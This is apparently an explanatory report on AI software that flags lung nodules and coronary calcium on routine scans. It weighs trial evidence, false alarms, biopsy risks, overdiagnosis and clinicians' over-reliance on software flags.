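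Trials of calcium screening have been disappointing so far. In the Danish DANCAVAS trial, researchers invited 16,736 men to screening that included a calcium score and did not invite another 29,790. After just over five years, deaths did not differ significantly between the groups, according to AuntMinnie's *Cardiac screening including CT may not reduce mortality*. DANCAVAS 2 tested similar screening in 31,268 men aged 60 to 64 and also found no significant reduction in deaths (American College of Cardiology, 2025). About two in five of the invited men in each trial did not attend, which would have diluted any benefit.

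On 31 August, the European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported a more direct test. Doctors used coronary calcium to decide who should start a statin in one group and traditional risk factors in the other. Major cardiovascular events did not differ between the groups, but there were fewer than expected, so the trial could have missed a real difference.

That trial compared two ways of assessing risk, so an incidental score could help more in patients whose risk nobody had assessed. Jenkins's *Study supports use of coronary artery calcium score* describes an Australian trial in which calcium scoring combined with preventive care slowed the build-up of plaque in people with a family history of heart disease. Less plaque should mean fewer heart attacks, but the finding is not direct evidence of that.

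In NOTIFY-1, notifying 100 patients of the finding led to about 44 more of them taking a statin. If each of those 44 had a 10% chance of a heart attack or stroke over ten years, and statins cut that risk by a quarter, notifying 100 patients would prevent roughly one event. This would be a worthwhile gain from a scan the patients had already had, but the estimate assumes that they keep taking the drug for ten years.

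A trial would need thousands of patients to confirm an effect of that size. NOTIFY 2 will compare notification with usual care and count cardiovascular events over ten years. Patel and Williams wrote in April 2026 that no randomised trial had yet tested whether reporting incidental calcium prevents such events. Another trial, in patients having lung cancer screening, was meant to count deaths, heart attacks and strokes, but the trial-listing website Syfrah now shows it as withdrawn.

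### False alarms and biopsies

Suppose a program with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity reads 1,000 chest CTs, ten of them from patients with lung cancer. It flags nine of the ten patients with cancer and 20% of the 990 without it, or 198 people. Only nine of the 207 flagged patients have cancer, or one in 23.

The result changes a great deal with the patients and the specificity:

| Cancers per 1,000 scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients flagged | Flagged patients with cancer |
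|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | 80% | 221 | 27 (12%) |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 207 | 9 (4%) |
| 10 | 90% | 95% | About 59 | 9 (15%) |
| 2 | 90% | 80% | About 201 | About 2 (1%) |

The last row might describe a hospital that scans many young people after accidents. It would have nearly as many flags as a hospital in the second row, but only a fifth as many cancers.

Most people with a false alarm need at most another CT. A low-dose scan gives them about as much radiation as six months of natural background, and they may spend months worrying. A needle biopsy is riskier. In 2011 Wiener and colleagues studied nearly 16,000 needle biopsies of lung nodules in the United States. The lung partly or fully collapsed in 15% of cases, and 6.6% of patients needed a chest tube. If 20 of the 198 people with false alarms had a needle biopsy, about three would have a collapsed lung and about one would need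 a tube.

Not every flag leads to a referral, because radiologists reject some of the marks and guidelines rule out routine follow-up for most small nodules. If radiologists rejected half of the 198 false alarms and a 6 mm threshold removed two-thirds of the rest, 33 would remain. Nine of the remaining 42 patients, or about one in five, would then have cancer. These steps can remove most flagged patients, as in PINPOINT, where only 619 of 40,954 reached the clinic.

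However, if one of the nine cancers were still under 6 mm, the threshold would delay its diagnosis. Radiologists can also dismiss a real cancer as a false alarm, and checking the marks takes time. Readers in LungIMPACT reported that they could dismiss most false marks quickly, but only once they knew the software's weaknesses.

### Overdiagnosis

A program can correctly flag a cancer and still harm the patient. Some lung cancers grow so slowly that the patient would have died of something else without ever noticing them. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and the patient may lose part of a lung for no benefit. Because a biopsy confirms the cancer, an accuracy study would count the finding as a success rather than a false alarm.

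Nobody can tell which patients are overdiagnosed, so researchers compare the total number of cancers in screened and unscreened groups. In an early estimate from NLST, about 18% of the lung cancers found by CT were overdiagnosed. After longer follow-up the estimate fell to about 3%, because later diagnoses in the X-ray group closed much of the gap between the two groups.

Overdiagnosis could be more common among patients with incidental nodules than among people in the screening trials. Trial participants had to be fit enough for treatment, while hospitals scan many people who are old or seriously ill. An 85-year-old with heart failure is less likely to live long enough for a slow-growing cancer to matter. Doctors can reduce the harm by watching a nodule for growth, or by leaving it alone if the patient could not benefit from treatment. A protocol in qTrack would need to allow for these options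 instead of referring every patient to a specialist.

Calcium scores can also lead to unnecessary treatment. Most people with a moderate score will not have a heart attack in the next ten years, so many will take a daily statin without benefiting. The extra stress tests in NOTIFY-1 may have helped some patients, but others probably didn't need them. Anxiety seems to be a smaller concern. In ROBINSCA, a Dutch trial of calcium screening, people with high scores were slightly more anxious than others, but Patel and Williams report that the difference was too small to matter clinically. Fewer people were also advised to take preventive drugs after calcium screening than after risk-factor screening, so a score can spare some people treatment.

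### Relying too much on the software

Doctors may look less carefully at a scan the software has not flagged. They may also stop trusting the software after too many false alarms and dismiss a real cancer. Woznitza and colleagues give this as one reason why NICE, the body that advises the English health service on treatments, has not recommended any AI product for reading chest X-rays.

In their trial, readers disagreed with the software on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total, and had to choose between their own judgement and its output. Experts reviewed 26,505 of those X-rays and found nothing that needed action in 21,511. The researchers report that 6,750 did need action, but this seems to include the 1,756 that nobody reviewed. The correct figure is 4,994, or 19% of those reviewed, and most of these needed only a primary care doctor's attention.

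qXR's nodule flags were a particular problem. Among the X-rays with a disagreement, experts confirmed 1,306 of these flags and rejected 5,783. A reader who sees more than four false flags for every true one could easily start to ignore them. Yet 150 of the rejected flags (2.6%) were on X-rays of people later diagnosed with lung cancer. The rate was 0.7% where the experts agreed with qXR that there was no nodule. Some of the cancers were probably elsewhere on the X-ray, but others may have been nodules that the experts were wrong to reject.

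In 33 of the 558 people with cancer, both the reader and qXR reported a normal X-ray, and their median time to diagnosis was 177 days. The cancers may not have been visible at that stage. But the readers knew qXR's result, so the trial can't show whether they would have examined the X-rays more carefully without it.

The same could happen with qCT CAC. A score of zero on a routine chest CT doesn't rule out artery disease, because the scan can miss small deposits and some plaque contains no calcium. A doctor who took the zero as an all-clear might withhold treatment that the patient's smoking and blood pressure already justified.

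Hospitals can reduce the risk by having radiologists read each scan before they see the software's marks. This keeps the first reading independent, but it takes longer than reading with the marks on the screen. Radiologists could still dismiss a correct mark afterwards, so hospitals would need to check a sample of the rejected marks.
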